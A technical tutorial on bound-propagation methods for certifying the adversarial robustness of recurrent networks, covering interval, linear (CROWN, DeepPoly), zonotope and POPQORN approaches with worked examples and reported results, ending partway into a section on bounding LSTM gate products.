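# Bound Propagation for Recurrent Networks and What Transformer Verification Took from It

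## Recurrent classifiers, robustness certificates and three ways to carry bounds

Bound propagation is a family of methods for proving bounds on a neural network's outputs when its input varies within stated limits, usually to show that a classifier is robust. A classifier that labels a photograph, a recording or a sentence correctly may change its answer after an alteration too small for a person to care about. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Finding one shows that the classifier is fragile, but a failed search proves little, since a better one might succeed. Bound propagation instead computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron could take. The ranges at the output can then show that no permitted alteration changes the classifier's answer.

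Researchers first built these methods for feed-forward networks, in which data passes once from the first layer to the last. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups extended them to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and were then widely used for speech and text. To do this, they had to bound products of two varying quantities. The same problem arises in transformers, which have since replaced recurrent networks in most language work, because their attention mechanism multiplies activations by one another.

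### What a recurrent network computes

At time step $t$ a recurrent network receives an input vector $x^{(t)}$, also known as a frame. It may be a word embedding (a list of numbers that stands for a word), a slice of audio or some rows of an image. The network combines the frame with a state $h^{(t-1)}$ left over from the step before. In the simplest design, the vanilla RNN, the update is

$$h^{(t)} = \varphi\left(W x^{(t)} + U h^{(t-1)} + b\right).$$

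The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$ come from training and stay the same at every step. The function $\varphi$, often tanh, acts on each coordinate separately, and its input is called the pre-activation. After the last step $T$, an affine layer (a fixed matrix times a vector, plus a constant) turns the state into a score for each class, $F(X) = W_F h^{(T)} + b_F$. The predicted class is the one with the highest score.

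The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, carries a second vector, the cell state $c^{(t)}$, and regulates it with gates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f^{(t)} &= \sigma\left(W_f x^{(t)} + U_f h^{(t-1)} + b_f\right) &&\text{(forget gate)}\\
i^{(t)} &= \sigma\left(W_i x^{(t)} + U_i h^{(t-1)} + b_i\right) &&\text{(input gate)}\\
o^{(t)} &= \sigma\left(W_o x^{(t)} + U_o h^{(t-1)} + b_o\right) &&\text{(output gate)}\\
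g^{(t)} &= \tanh\left(W_g x^{(t)} + U_g h^{(t-1)} + b_g\right) &&\text{(candidate)}\\
c^{(t)} &= f^{(t)} \odot c^{(t-1)} + i^{(t)} \odot g^{(t)} &&\text{(cell state)}\\
h^{(t)} &= o^{(t)} \odot \tanh\left(c^{(t)}\right) &&\text{(hidden state)}
\end{aligned}
$$

$\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate controls how much of the old cell state is kept, from almost none when the gate is near 0 to almost all when it is near 1.

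The first four equations are no harder to bound than the vanilla update, since each applies fixed weights to the varying vectors and then a function of one variable. The last two are harder because they contain three gate products: the forget gate times the old cell state, the input gate times the candidate, and the output gate times the tanh of the new cell state. Once a frame has changed, both factors of each product can vary, and not independently, because both depend on the same earlier frames. The exception is the forget-gate product at the first step, where the old cell state is constant. If $v$ is the gate's input, each product has the form $\sigma(v)\cdot z$ or $\sigma(v)\cdot\tanh(z)$. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) called this coupling cross-nonlinearity.

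### What a certificate covers

Take an input sequence $X_0$ that the network correctly assigns to class $j$, and a set $B$ of permitted alterations of it. The certification question is whether

$$F_j(X) > F_i(X) \quad \text{for every other class } i \text{ and every } X \in B.$$

A proof that the answer is yes is a certificate for $X_0$. The work on recurrent networks uses two kinds of set $B$.

A norm ball lets an attacker move a frame from $x_0^{(k)}$ to any $x^{(k)}$ with $\lVert x^{(k)} - x_0^{(k)} \rVert_p \le \epsilon$. The number $p$ sets the distance measure: $p=\infty$ limits the largest change to any one coordinate, $p=2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance and $p=1$ adds up the absolute changes. Ko and colleagues let every frame move inside its own ball, which resembles camera noise, or let only one frame move, which measures how much the output depends on a single word. For speech,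 *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applied the $p=\infty$ ball to the audio signal and gave its size in decibels relative to the recording.

A norm ball suits text less well, because a slightly shifted embedding usually corresponds to no word. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, therefore gave each position $i$ a finite word substitution set $S(x,i)$ containing the original word and some similar ones, such as "movies" for "films" or "delivered" for "made". The attacker may replace every word at once. The number of variants is the product of the set sizes. For film reviews in the IMDB dataset, its median was $10^{31}$ and its maximum $10^{271}$, too many to check one by one. To propagate these sets, Jia and colleagues drew the smallest axis-aligned box around the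 embeddings of the allowed words, taking the minimum and maximum of each coordinate. The box also contains many points that aren't word embeddings, which makes the bounds less precise, but a proof for the whole box still holds for the words in it. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) likewise applied interval bounds to discrete changes in text.

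A bound is sound if no permitted input can violate it, and a certificate is reliable only if its bounds are sound. Conversely, a verifier is complete if it certifies every input that is in fact robust. Exact verification is computationally demanding. For networks built from ReLU units, which compute $\max(0,y)$, finding the smallest harmful change is NP-complete, and Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) noted in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that the exact solver Reluplex could need several hours for one example on a network of 300 neurons. Bound propagation alone is faster but incomplete. When it fails to certify an input, an adversarial example may exist, or the bounds may be too loose.

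Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate. It is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under the worst permitted attack. For norm balls, researchers often report a radius instead, using bisection to find the largest $\epsilon$ at which the proof still succeeds.

A certificate applies only to one input and one set of changes, not to the next sentence in the test set or a synonym left out of $S(x,i)$. It also describes the network as an exact mathematical function, which can differ from what the network computes in floating-point arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) planted misbehaviour that depends on the precision or order of floating-point operations in deployment, and every verifier they tested missed some of it.

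### Intervals

The cheapest way to carry bounds is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper number for each neuron forward through the network. For an affine layer $z = Wu + b$ whose inputs lie between $\underline{u}$ and $\overline{u}$, *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) states the rule in terms of a centre $m = (\overline{u}+\underline{u})/2$ and a radius $r = (\overline{u}-\underline{u})/2$:

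$$\overline{z} = Wm + |W|\,r + b, \qquad \underline{z} = Wm - |W|\,r + b,$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. A function that never decreases, such as sigmoid or tanh, needs only its values at the two ends of the range. These two rules cover an ordinary feed-forward image classifier, the setting in which *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) used them.

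Gates need a third rule, which Jia and colleagues supplied. If one factor lies in $[\ell_1,u_1]$ and the other in $[\ell_2,u_2]$, the extreme values of their product occur at the corners of that rectangle, so the bounds are the smallest and largest of $\ell_1\ell_2$, $\ell_1u_2$, $u_1\ell_2$ and $u_1u_2$. With a forget gate in $[0.3, 0.6]$ and an old cell state in $[-1, 2]$, the corners are −0.3, 0.6, −0.6 and 1.2, and the product lies in $[-0.6, 1.2]$. These bounds are exact when the factors vary independently, but the factors in an LSTM don't. If the gate fell linearly from 0.6 to 0.3 as the cell state rose from −1 to 2, for example, the product would never exceed 0.6, half the computed upper bound.

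Intervals lose the same kind of information in affine layers. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, used a toy network whose first layer shows it well. Two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range over $[-1,1]$, and the layer computes

$$x_3 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad x_4 = x_1 - x_2.$$

The interval rule correctly gives $[-2,2]$ for both. If a later layer adds them, the rule gives $[-4,4]$, although $x_3+x_4$ equals $2x_1$ and must lie in $[-2,2]$. The box for $(x_3,x_4)$ includes the corner $(2,2)$, which no permitted input reaches.

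### Linear bounds with backward substitution

Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of earlier neurons, whereas IBP uses constants. The verifier substitutes these functions backwards until the bounds depend only on the input. In the toy layer, $x_3+x_4$ becomes $(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)=2x_1$, and the spurious range disappears. Zhang and colleagues named their version CROWN, and Singh and colleagues named theirs DeepPoly.

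Nonlinear functions require a relaxation. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation $y$ is known to lie in $[l,u]$. The verifier picks two straight lines with

$$\alpha_L\, y + \beta_L \;\le\; s(y) \;\le\; \alpha_U\, y + \beta_U \qquad \text{for all } y\in[l,u],$$

where $s$ is the nonlinearity. To bound a weighted sum $\sum_r w_r\, s(y_r)$ from above, it replaces $s(y_r)$ by the upper line where $w_r$ is positive and by the lower line where $w_r$ is negative. The result is linear in the pre-activations, which are themselves affine in the layer before, and the same replacement can begin again one layer down. At the input there remains a single expression $\Lambda x + \text{constant}$, whose maximum over a norm ball has a closed form:

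$$\Lambda x_0 + \epsilon\,\lVert \Lambda \rVert_q + \text{constant}, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

For $p=\infty$ the middle term is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients.

Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped, curving upwards (convex) to the left of zero and downwards (concave) to the right. CROWN chooses its bounding lines based on this curvature.

- If the whole range lies at or above zero, the chord between the curve's two end points runs below the curve, and a tangent at any point of the range runs above it.
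- If the whole range lies at or below zero, the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower one.
- If the range straddles zero, the upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve at some $d \ge 0$, where $\frac{s(d)-s(l)}{d-l} = s'(d)$. Bisection finds $d$; if it falls beyond $u$, the chord serves instead. The lower line is the mirror image, from the right end point to a tangent point at or below zero.

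For tanh on $[-1,1]$, the upper line starts at the curve's left end, touches the curve again near 0.46 and ends 0.11 above it at the right end. DeepPoly avoids the search. When the range straddles zero, it takes the smaller of the two end slopes, here 0.42, and draws the upper line through the right end point. This is faster, but the line lies 0.68 above the curve at −1. Tighter lines usually help, but *Fastened CROWN* (2019) reports cases in which they produced looser final bounds. A line's slope affects both how closely it fits the curve and how terms cancel further back in the network.

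Singh and colleagues' toy network shows how much substitution tightens bounds when a network has nonlinearities. After the first layer, the network applies ReLU to $x_3$ and $x_4$ and adds the results. Each ReLU output lies between 0 and $0.5y+1$, where $y$ is its input, so the sum is at most $0.5x_3+0.5x_4+2 = x_1+2$, which is at most 3. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4. The true maximum is 2, so the relaxation still leaves the substitution bound too high by 1.

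The gain can determine whether a proof succeeds. At the output of the same network, one score lies in $[1, 5.5]$ and the other in $[0, 2]$. Because these ranges overlap, they don't prove which score is larger. The verifier can instead treat the first score minus the second as one more neuron and substitute its expression back to the input. The terms the scores share then cancel, and the difference is shown to be at least 1, which completes the proof.

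This takes more computation than a forward pass. The verifier must first compute the range $[l,u]$ that each pair of lines depends on, which requires a separate backward pass for each layer. Zhang and colleagues give the total complexity for $m$ layers of $n$ neurons as $O(m^2n^3)$.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set of vectors written as a centre plus shared noise terms. Each coordinate has the form

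$$\hat{x} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \alpha_p\varepsilon_p, \qquad \varepsilon_i\in[-1,1],$$

and different coordinates may use the same $\varepsilon_i$. The sharing records how neurons vary together. In the toy layer $x_1=\varepsilon_1$ and $x_2=\varepsilon_2$, so $x_3=\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$, $x_4=\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2$, and their sum is $2\varepsilon_1$. Affine layers are always exact in this form, and a single forward pass handles them.

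For S-shaped functions the form cannot be exact. In 2018 Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, presented a verifier named DeepZ that encloses the curve between two parallel lines and gives the gap between them a new noise term:

$$\hat{y} = \lambda\hat{x} + \mu_1 + \mu_2\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \min\left(s'(l), s'(u)\right),$$

$$\mu_1 = \tfrac12\left(s(u)+s(l)-\lambda(u+l)\right), \qquad \mu_2 = \tfrac12\left(s(u)-s(l)-\lambda(u-l)\right).$$

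For tanh on $[-1,1]$ this comes to roughly $0.42\hat{x} + 0.34\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$, the same strip that DeepPoly uses on that range. The two part ways where a better pair of lines would not be parallel, since a zonotope has to use one slope for both. ReLU is such a case, and there the zonotope's lower bound suffers:

| Method | Range for $x_3+x_4$ | Range for $\text{ReLU}(x_3)+\text{ReLU}(x_4)$ |
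|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −4 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly) | −2 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | −2 to 2 | −1 to 3 |
| True range | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

The drawback of a zonotope is its growing number of noise terms. Nearly every sigmoid or tanh adds one, and each later operation has to process all of them.

### Why feed-forward verifiers did not simply apply

By the end of 2018, verifiers could handle sigmoid and tanh, and Zhang and colleagues had cited RNNs and LSTMs as a reason to look beyond ReLU. But when Ko and colleagues compared eight earlier methods in 2019, they found none that covered recurrent structures. Ryou and colleagues mention two other early verifiers, neither of which handled LSTMs. One used mixed-integer programming and worked only for recurrent networks with ReLU units, and the other used automatically inferred invariants and worked only for vanilla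 RNNs.

Unrolled in time, a recurrent network that reads $T$ frames resembles a feed-forward network with $T$ layers, except that a new perturbed frame enters at every layer. CROWN and other earlier verifiers can't be applied unchanged because they were designed for networks whose whole input enters at the first layer. For a recurrent network, the backward pass has to split its expression at each step, set aside the part that depends on $x^{(t)}$ and carry the part that depends on $h^{(t-1)}$ further back. The final bound then has a separate term for each frame, which also makes it possible to perturb one word and keep the others fixed.

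The verifier must compute new lines for every neuron at every step, even though the matrix $U$ is reused, because the ranges of the pre-activations change. The depth equals the length of the sequence, so computation that grows with the square of the depth is a bigger problem for a long recording than for an image classifier of four or seven layers.

For a vanilla RNN these are matters of bookkeeping, and the lines above and below tanh still suffice. The LSTM's gate products need more, because a line bounds a function of one variable and $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ has two. Treating the gate as a fixed coefficient would be unsound, since the gate changes with the input. The four-corner rule is sound but discards the dependence between the factors, which linear bounds are meant to preserve. A linear method needs planes above and below the surface over the rectangle of possible $(v,z)$ values. The surface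 is neither convex nor concave, so no counterpart of the tangent-and-chord recipe gives the best planes in closed form. POPQORN (Ko et al., 2019) found its planes by numerical optimisation and carried them back through the time steps.

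## Carrying linear bounds back through the time steps: POPQORN

POPQORN, short for Propagated-output Quantified Robustness for RNNs, takes a trained network, an input sequence $X_0$ and a norm, and returns a radius $\epsilon$ within which no change to the frames can alter the predicted class. Ko and colleagues developed it for vanilla RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM). For a fixed $\epsilon$, POPQORN computes upper and lower bounds on each class score. It repeats this computation in a binary search over $\epsilon$.

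### Finding the ranges

Like CROWN, the routine has to find the range of every pre-activation before it can bound the output. It works forward through the sequence. At step 1 the pre-activation

$$y^{(1)} = W x^{(1)} + U h^{(0)} + b$$

is an affine function of the first frame, because the initial state $h^{(0)}$ is a constant. Its range is therefore exact. With this range the routine draws an upper and a lower line for every neuron of step 1. The pre-activation $y^{(2)}$ depends on $h^{(1)}$, which those lines now enclose, so a backward pass through one step gives a range for $y^{(2)}$ and lines for step 2. The range of $y^{(3)}$ takes a pass through steps 2 and 1, and so on to the end.

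For a sequence of $T$ steps, this adds up to $T(T-1)/2$ single-step substitutions before the routine reaches the output, which is 6 for 4 frames and 91 for 14.

### The backward pass

These passes all have the same form as the final one, which starts from a class score. Suppose we want an upper bound on $F_j$, and let the row vector $p^{(t)}$ hold the coefficients of the state $h^{(t)}$. At the output, $p^{(T)}$ is the $j$-th row of $W_F$.

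At step $t$ the routine replaces each coordinate $h_r^{(t)} = \varphi(y_r^{(t)})$ by its upper or lower line according to the sign of $p_r^{(t)}$, as in a feed-forward network. With $\lambda^{(t)}$ for the slopes of the chosen lines and $\delta^{(t)}$ for their intercepts,

$$p^{(t)} h^{(t)} \;\le\; \Lambda^{(t)} y^{(t)} + p^{(t)}\delta^{(t)}, \qquad \Lambda^{(t)} = p^{(t)} \odot \lambda^{(t)}.$$

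Writing out $y^{(t)}$ splits the first term on the right into $\Lambda^{(t)} W x^{(t)}$, which the routine sets aside, a constant $\Lambda^{(t)} b$, and $\Lambda^{(t)} U h^{(t-1)}$, which it carries back. The new coefficients are

$$p^{(t-1)} = \Lambda^{(t)} U,$$

and the same replacement begins again one step earlier. The signs in $p^{(t-1)}$ depend on where the pass started. A neuron may contribute its upper line to the bound on one class score and its lower line to the bound on another.

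After step 1 only frames and constants are left:

$$F_j(X) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Lambda^{(t)} W x^{(t)} + C, \qquad C = b_{F,j} + p^{(0)}h^{(0)} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\Lambda^{(t)} b + p^{(t)}\delta^{(t)}\right).$$

Hölder's inequality, which also gives CROWN its closed-form maximum over a norm ball, turns this function into a number (again with $1/p+1/q=1$). Each frame has its own ball, so the worst changes to different frames don't compete with one another and their effects add:

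$$\gamma_j^U = C + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\Lambda^{(t)} W x_0^{(t)} + \epsilon\,\lVert \Lambda^{(t)} W\rVert_q\right).$$

To let only one frame vary, the routine keeps that frame's $\epsilon$ term and drops the others. The same recursion gives the lower bound $\gamma_j^L$, with the two lines swapped and the $\epsilon$ terms subtracted.

The Hölder step is exact, so all the looseness comes from the lines. *Fastened CROWN*, a follow-up from the same year by an overlapping group, proved a stronger result for feed-forward networks. If each neuron has one upper and one lower line, and every pass uses the same lines, backward substitution reaches the optimum of the linear program those lines define, so a general-purpose solver would find the same bound more slowly.

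### A two-step example

Take a network with a single neuron, no bias and two steps:

$$h^{(k)} = \tanh\left(0.5\,h^{(k-1)} + x^{(k)}\right), \qquad h^{(0)}=0, \qquad F = h^{(2)} - 0.5\,h^{(1)}.$$

Both inputs range over $[-0.5, 0.5]$, and we want an upper bound on $F$. Here the output uses both states, so the pass adds $-0.5$ to the coefficient of $h^{(1)}$ when it reaches that state.

At step 1 the pre-activation is simply $x^{(1)}$, with range $[-0.5,0.5]$. The lines that CROWN prescribes for this range touch the curve near $\pm0.244$ and give

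$$0.943\,x^{(1)} - 0.009 \;\le\; h^{(1)} \;\le\; 0.943\,x^{(1)} + 0.009.$$

The pre-activation of step 2 is $0.5\,h^{(1)} + x^{(2)}$. The upper line for $h^{(1)}$ bounds it above by $0.471\,x^{(1)} + x^{(2)} + 0.005$, which is at most 0.740. By symmetry, the pre-activation is at least −0.740. On that range, the upper line for the second tanh is $0.886\,y^{(2)} + 0.026$.

Now the pass runs backwards from the output. The coefficient of $h^{(2)}$ is 1, so the upper line replaces it:

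$$F \;\le\; 0.886\left(0.5\,h^{(1)} + x^{(2)}\right) + 0.026 - 0.5\,h^{(1)} \;=\; -0.057\,h^{(1)} + 0.886\,x^{(2)} + 0.026.$$

The coefficient of $h^{(1)}$ is negative, which calls for the lower line:

$$F \;\le\; -0.054\,x^{(1)} + 0.886\,x^{(2)} + 0.027 \;\le\; 0.5\,(0.054+0.886) + 0.027 \;\approx\; 0.497.$$

The true maximum is about 0.494, at $x^{(1)}=-0.5$ and $x^{(2)}=0.5$. Interval bound propagation gives 0.855.

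The difference arises because $h^{(1)}$ enters $F$ twice. It raises the output through the second tanh, with a coefficient of about 0.443 in the linear bound, and lowers it through the last term, with a coefficient of −0.5. Backward substitution adds these coefficients before choosing a value for $h^{(1)}$, which leaves only about −0.057. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, using $h^{(1)} = 0.462$ in the second tanh, which gives $\tanh(0.731) = 0.624$, and $h^{(1)} = -0.462$ in the last term, which adds 0.231. No input produces both values of $h^{(1)}$. At the true maximum, $h^{(1)}$ is −0.462 in both terms, so the second tanh contributes only 0.263.

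Linear bounds aren't tighter at every stage, though. For the range of $y^{(2)}$, where nothing cancels, intervals give 0.731 and the linear pass gave 0.740, because the steep upper line for $h^{(1)}$ lies above the curve at the right end. DeepPoly's flatter line meets the curve there and would also have given 0.731. If the verifier uses the tighter range for $y^{(2)}$ and keeps CROWN's lines for everything else, the final bound drops from 0.497 to 0.496. So the best line for a neuron depends on which quantity the verifier is bounding.

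*Fastened CROWN* exploits this by letting each target neuron have its own bounding lines in earlier layers and improving those lines by gradient descent on the final bound. On small sigmoid networks for a sensor-diagnosis task, it increased CROWN's average certified radius by 39% at 4 layers, 89% at 8 and 93% at 12. The method also applies in principle to POPQORN, but these gains are for feed-forward networks.

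### Searching for the radius

The routine certifies a given $\epsilon$ if $\gamma_j^L(\epsilon) \ge \gamma_i^U(\epsilon)$ for every class $i$ other than the predicted class $j$. This condition can't be solved directly for $\epsilon$, because $\epsilon$ appears as a factor in the Hölder terms and also affects all the slopes and intercepts through the pre-activation ranges, which widen as $\epsilon$ grows. Ko and colleagues therefore use binary search. They start from some positive $\epsilon$, raise it when the test succeeds and lower it when the test fails, and stop at a set tolerance or number of trials. Each trial repeats the whole computation, including the pre-activation ranges. The search may stop short of the largest certifiable radius, but any $\epsilon$ that passed the test is a valid certificate.

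Suppose the two-step network decides between two classes, with the correct class ahead by $0.6 - F$. At the original input, where both frames are zero, this margin is 0.6. Bisection ends at a radius of about 0.608 with the backward linear bounds and 0.322 with intervals. The smallest perturbation that reduces the margin to zero is about 0.612.

Ko and colleagues state a test that compares separately computed bounds on two scores, so it misses the cancellation that comes from bounding their difference directly. Zhang and colleagues had already noted that CROWN can bound the difference this way.

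### The LSTM recursion

An LSTM passes two vectors from step to step, so the backward pass must carry coefficients for both, $p^{(t)}$ for the hidden state and $s^{(t)}$ for the cell state. It starts with $p^{(T)}$ equal to the $j$-th row of $W_F$ and $s^{(T)}=0$. We assume for now that each gate product, with gate input $v$ and second input $z$, has upper and lower bounding planes of the form $A v + B z + C$. Ko and colleagues find these planes by gradient descent.

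The hidden state is the product $\sigma(y_o^{(t)})\odot\tanh(c^{(t)})$. For each coordinate the sign of $p_r^{(t)}$ decides between the upper and the lower plane, just as it decided between two lines before. The plane leaves one term in the output gate's pre-activation and one in the cell state. The latter joins the coefficient that the cell state already had:

$$q^{(t)} = s^{(t)} + p^{(t)}\odot B^{oc}.$$

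The superscript records which quantities the plane couples, here the output gate and the cell state. Next the pass opens up the cell state, which is the sum of two more products, forget gate times old cell state and input gate times candidate. Now the sign of $q_r^{(t)}$ selects the planes. Once the four gate pre-activations have been written out in terms of $x^{(t)}$ and $h^{(t-1)}$, the coefficients for the previous step are

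$$
\begin{aligned}
s^{(t-1)} &= q^{(t)}\odot B^{fc},\\
p^{(t-1)} &= (p^{(t)}\odot A^{oc})\,U_o + (q^{(t)}\odot A^{fc})\,U_f + (q^{(t)}\odot A^{ig})\,U_i + (q^{(t)}\odot B^{ig})\,U_g.
\end{aligned}
$$

The coefficient of the frame $x^{(t)}$ is the second expression with each $U$ replaced by the matching $W$. Everything after that is unchanged, including the Hölder step and the binary search.

An LSTM needs more ranges computed in advance than a vanilla RNN, which needs one per neuron and time step. The LSTM needs five, for the four gate pre-activations and the cell state, because each plane is valid only on a rectangle of known size. The ranges of the cell state come from the same kind of backward pass, started from $c^{(t)}$ instead of a class score.

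The linear bound at step $t$ depends on both $h^{(t-1)}$ and $c^{(t-1)}$. Replacing $h^{(t-1)}$ with its plane adds another term in $c^{(t-1)}$, and contributions with opposite signs cancel, as in the two-step example. The bound therefore keeps some of the dependence between gate and state, although replacing each product with a plane loses part of it.

### Certified radii on digit images

The main experiment covers 12 networks, seven vanilla RNNs and five LSTMs, trained on MNIST images of handwritten digits. The networks have 4, 7 or 14 time steps and between 32 and 128 hidden units. Every frame may vary within its own ball. Ko and colleagues compared the certified radius with two numbers that carry no guarantee.

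One is an adaptation of CLEVER, a score that estimates how steeply the margin between two classes can change near the input. If $g = F_j - F_i$ is the margin and $L^t$ is the largest gradient norm with respect to frame $t$ within the region searched, then moving every frame by $\epsilon$ lowers $g$ by at most $\epsilon\sum_t L^t$. The class is then safe up to $g(X_0)/\sum_t L^t$, or up to the radius of the searched region if that is smaller. This would be a proof if the $L^t$ were known, but CLEVER only estimates them.

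The other number comes from an attack adapted from a well-known method by Carlini and Wagner. The adapted version first looks for any misclassified sequence, then shrinks the change. The attack's size is the largest change it makes to any frame. The smallest harmful perturbation for an input therefore lies between the certified radius and this size, at which the attack succeeds.

For the LSTMs with 32 units, Ko and colleagues report these averages:

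| Norm | Steps | Certified radius | CLEVER estimate | Attack | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p=\infty$ | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.0765 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| $p=\infty$ | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.0924 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| $p=\infty$ | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.1220 | 0.3148 | 32 |
| $p=2$ | 4 | 0.2321 | 0.8302 | 1.3321 | 5.7 |
| $p=2$ | 7 | 0.1400 | 0.7287 | 1.0733 | 7.7 |
| $p=2$ | 14 | 0.0593 | 0.6688 | 0.9088 | 15 |
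| $p=1$ | 4 | 1.1913 | 4.6858 | 4.9689 | 4.2 |
| $p=1$ | 7 | 0.5680 | 3.2266 | 3.2309 | 5.7 |
| $p=1$ | 14 | 0.1805 | 2.4880 | 2.0035 | 11 |

The gap is wide even at 4 steps, and by 14 steps it more than doubles in every norm. At least part of it comes from loose bounds, though a weak attack could also contribute. For one vanilla RNN trained on pen-stroke data, *Cert-RNN*, a later verifier built on zonotopes, certified radii 1.86 times as large as POPQORN's on average.

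CLEVER's estimates are closer to the attacks, but they are not certificates. In the bottom row, the average estimate is larger than the average successful attack, so the score overstates how safe the network is. The same happens for $p=1$ with four of the vanilla RNNs.

The radius $\epsilon$ applies to each frame, so comparing sequence lengths requires converting it to a radius for the whole sequence. If each of $T$ frames moves by $\epsilon$, the whole sequence moves by $T^{1/p}\epsilon$. In the max norm this factor is 1, and the certified radii can be compared directly. In the Euclidean norm it is $\sqrt{T}$. Between 4 and 14 steps, the Euclidean radius falls almost fourfold per frame, from 0.2321 to 0.0593, but only from 0.46 to 0.22 for the image as a whole. For $p=1$, a more than sixfold fall per frame becomes a fall from 4.8 to 2.5. After this correction, the certified radius falls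 by about half in all three norms.

The average successful attack, by contrast, grows from 0.2546 to 0.3148 in the max norm, and the corrected figures for the other norms grow too. This suggests that the bounds loosen with length rather than that the networks become more fragile, although the attacks might also get weaker on longer sequences. The corrected figures describe changes spread evenly over the frames, so the certificate does not cover an attacker who puts the same total change into a single frame.

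The certified radius depends much less on the network's width than on the sequence length. In the max norm at 4 steps, widening the network from 32 to 128 units raises the radius from 0.0190 to 0.0243 for the vanilla RNN and from 0.0202 to 0.0218 for the LSTM.

### One pen movement or one word at a time

In the other two experiments, Ko and colleagues fixed all frames but one and computed a Euclidean radius for the remaining frame. Repeating this for each position gives a radius for every frame in the sequence. A small radius means the verifier can guarantee the prediction only against small changes to that frame.

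They first did this with LSTMs that read handwritten digits as pen movements, with each frame giving the displacement from the previous point. In a "4", two points with small radii lie near the end of the first stroke and the start of the second, where a shift would alter the digit's shape. In a "1", the starting point has a fairly large radius, which makes sense if where the pen starts has little to do with the digit. Later points tend to have larger radii. Ko and colleagues explain that moving a point shifts only the points after it, so a late change alters the overall shape less.

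A second possible explanation is the verification method itself. States before the perturbed frame are constants and need no relaxation, so a change to the last frame passes through only one relaxed step, while a change to the first passes through all of them, and each adds some looseness. Radii would then grow towards the end of the sequence even if the network were equally sensitive to every frame. The large radius at the start of the "1" shows that this can't be the only cause, but the certified radii reflect both the network's sensitivity and the looseness of the bounds.

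The last experiment used LSTMs that classify questions by the kind of answer they call for. Each word got its own radius in the embedding space. The three words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in a question about a location. Ko and colleagues suggest that the radii could help tell important words from unimportant ones. Their evidence is a set of example sentences in which the ranking agrees with intuition, which is encouraging but doesn't properly test the idea.

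A word's radius covers a replacement word only if the replacement's embedding lies inside the ball. It also assumes that the other words stay fixed, so two words that are each safe to change alone may not be safe to change together. *Cert-RNN* counts the restriction to a single word or frame among POPQORN's practical weaknesses. The criticism is fair for the stroke and question experiments, but not for the digit images, where all frames change at once. Later verifiers for transformers still used per-word radii.

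### Running time

Ko and colleagues needed about 4 hours to certify 1,000 samples for LSTMs with 4 frames and a day for LSTMs with 14, using a server with 16 NVIDIA K80 GPUs. If all 16 were busy the whole time, each sample took roughly 4 minutes of GPU time at 4 frames and 23 minutes at 14. The remaining experiments took about 10 hours on a single GPU. The 14-step LSTM in the digit experiment had only 32 units. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues reported about one minute on one processor core for a feed-forward network with more than 10,000 neurons.

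The time rose about sixfold when the sequence became 3.5 times as long. Linear growth would have raised it 3.5-fold, and quadratic growth about twelvefold. An increase between the two is expected, because the number of backward substitutions grows quadratically with the sequence length, while the number of gate products grows linearly.

Later software needed less hardware. The documentation of auto_LiRPA, a general library for linear bounds, includes an LSTM text classifier that the library verifies by combining interval bounds with a backward linear pass. According to auto_LiRPA's *Reproducing Our NeurIPS 2020 Paper*, a single GPU is enough for the library's transformer and LSTM experiments. The tasks differ from POPQORN's, so this isn't a measured speed-up.

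In POPQORN, finding the planes accounts for much of the extra work in an LSTM. With 32 units and 14 steps, the network has about 1,300 gate products, each of which needs an upper and a lower plane, and POPQORN has to find the planes again for every $\epsilon$ that the binary search tries.

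## Enclosing a gate product between two planes

For every gate product, POPQORN's backward pass needs one plane above the surface and one below it. If the gate's pre-activation $v$ lies in $[l_v,u_v]$ and the other input $z$ lies in $[l_z,u_z]$, the planes must satisfy

$$A_L v + B_L z + C_L \;\le\; \sigma(v)\tanh(z) \;\le\; A_U v + B_U z + C_U$$

at every point of that rectangle, and likewise for $\sigma(v)\,z$. Many pairs of planes do this. All of them are sound, but they differ in how much looseness they add and in how long a verifier takes to find them.

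### The shape of the surface

A tangent can bound an S-shaped curve because the curve bends in only one direction on each side of zero. The surface $\sigma(v)\,z$ bends in both directions everywhere. The determinant of its second derivatives is

$$\sigma''(v)z\cdot 0-\sigma'(v)^2 = -\sigma'(v)^2 < 0,$$

which is the mark of a saddle. A plane that touches a saddle at an interior point also cuts through it, so a bounding plane can touch this surface only on the boundary of the rectangle.

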